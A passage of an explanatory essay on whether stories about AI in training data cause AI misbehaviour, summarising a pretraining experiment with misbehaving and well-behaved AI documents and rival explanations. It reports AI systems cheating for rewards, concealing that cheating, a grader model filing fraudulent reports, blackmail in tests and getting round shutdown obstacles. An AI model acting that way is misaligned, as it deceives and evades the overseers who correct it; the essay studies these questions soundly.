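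Even if good stories improve a model's behaviour, that also doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. Glasses, for example, correct poor sight whatever caused it. To find out whether bad stories were the cause, researchers would have to change the text a model is first trained on.

### Models trained on different texts

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four small language models on different text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including mentions of villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs misbehaving, and the other's showed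 them behaving well under pressure.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, taken from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor, as Agent-4 does, and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came mostly from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks, and none of the documents covered similar situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

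| What the model read | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The most striking result, in the last row, is that the good examples changed the model's choices even in scenarios they didn't cover. The bad examples had a surprisingly small effect. For each covered scenario, the model read about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose badly, yet its rate of bad choices rose by only six points in those scenarios and didn't rise in the others.

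A model that picked at random would choose the bad option half the time. Guessing can't explain the rate of 9%, but the rates of 45% and 51% are close to half, so they may come from a small model that is mostly guessing rather than one that has learned to behave badly.

The filtered model is better evidence that existing text about AI does some harm, since removing that text lowered the rate by 14 points in one group of scenarios and 18 in the other. But the filter removed journalism, research and fiction together, and the invented documents ranged from academic papers to film plots. The experiment therefore tested the effect of writing about AI in general, and can't show how much of that effect comes from novels and films.

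All four models then had the same post-training in conversation and safety. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training included text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned clearly what bad behaviour is may be easier to train out of it. When they added the documents about misbehaving AIs only near the end of pretraining, however, some of the harm remained after post-training.

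The researchers trained each model only once because each version of the experiment was expensive, so they can't be sure how much the results would vary between runs. This uncertainty matters more for a difference of six points than for one of 36. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than resisting temptation during a long task, and these models were too weak for long tasks. They were far smaller than commercial models, and their post-training left out reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of building agents.

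### Rival explanations

That missing stage may matter a great deal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In an essay that Forlini quotes, Yoshua Bengio argued that OpenAI's agents had probably been rewarded for cheating. If the scoring program doesn't detect a cheat, it still gives the reward, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. Palisade similarly suspected that training on maths and coding had rewarded the models in its shutdown tests for getting round obstacles more than for following instructions. Both explanations could hold even if the models had never been trained on science fiction.

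OpenAI's own scoring adds some support. In the hospital data case, an automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. On October 6, another model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own.

A model might also arrive at blackmail by reasoning that it would help. The reasoning about Kyle and American interests is valid planning, and following it does not require having seen *2001*. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the story hypothesis, because a model imitating a scheming AI would write the same reasoning.

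The explanations make different predictions. If the behaviour comes from stories, it should be most common in situations that resemble a story, and it should change if the character is renamed or the system is trained on kinder fiction. Anthropic found this pattern in its blackmail tests. If the behaviour comes from rewards for cheating, it should be most common in ordinary tasks with a measurable result, and kinder fiction should make less difference. Most of OpenAI's incidents seem to fit this second pattern. The story hypothesis therefore seems to explain the blackmail better than the Medicare incident.

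Both could contribute to a single case. A model might learn to cheat because it was rewarded for cheating, and then describe what it was doing in the language of a rebellious machine. The 27 notes could have arisen this way, but no experiment has tested that explanation. According to Global News, the notes also included instructions for the model to conceal its cheating.

### Whether writers should change what they publish

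If stories do shape AI systems, a novel about a murderous computer may make real AI systems behave very slightly worse. So may a scenario published as a warning, such as *AI 2027*. One group, Hyperstition, has already started to write stories for AI systems. Its team assembled hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, and Tice and colleagues thank the group for some of the material in their experiment.

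A single writer would have little influence, however. The documents about misbehaving AIs came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or more than 40,000 long novels at roughly 130,000 tokens each, and they raised the rate by six points in some scenarios and not at all in others. Famous stories might have more influence than their length suggests, because people retell and discuss them so often, but nobody has measured this.

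Developers are in a much better position to act because they decide what their models are trained on and in what order. Adding good examples during only the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with a final rate of 15% compared with 13%. It lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by a few points. Anthropic got a clear improvement from the equivalent of about a hundred novels. Neither method requires anyone to stop publishing stories about dangerous machines. Adding good examples also worked considerably better than filtering out discussion of AI.

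Self-censorship would also leave people less prepared for an AI that deceives its developers, because they would never have read about one. Researchers need to describe such failures to each other to prevent them. Self-censorship might not even help the models. The good documents in the experiment often describe an AI that considers the harmful option before rejecting it, and a model that had never come across that option might not recognise it.

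The case for withholding technical writing is stronger than the case for withholding fiction. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. A developer could also remove these discussions from the training data and leave them online for people to read.
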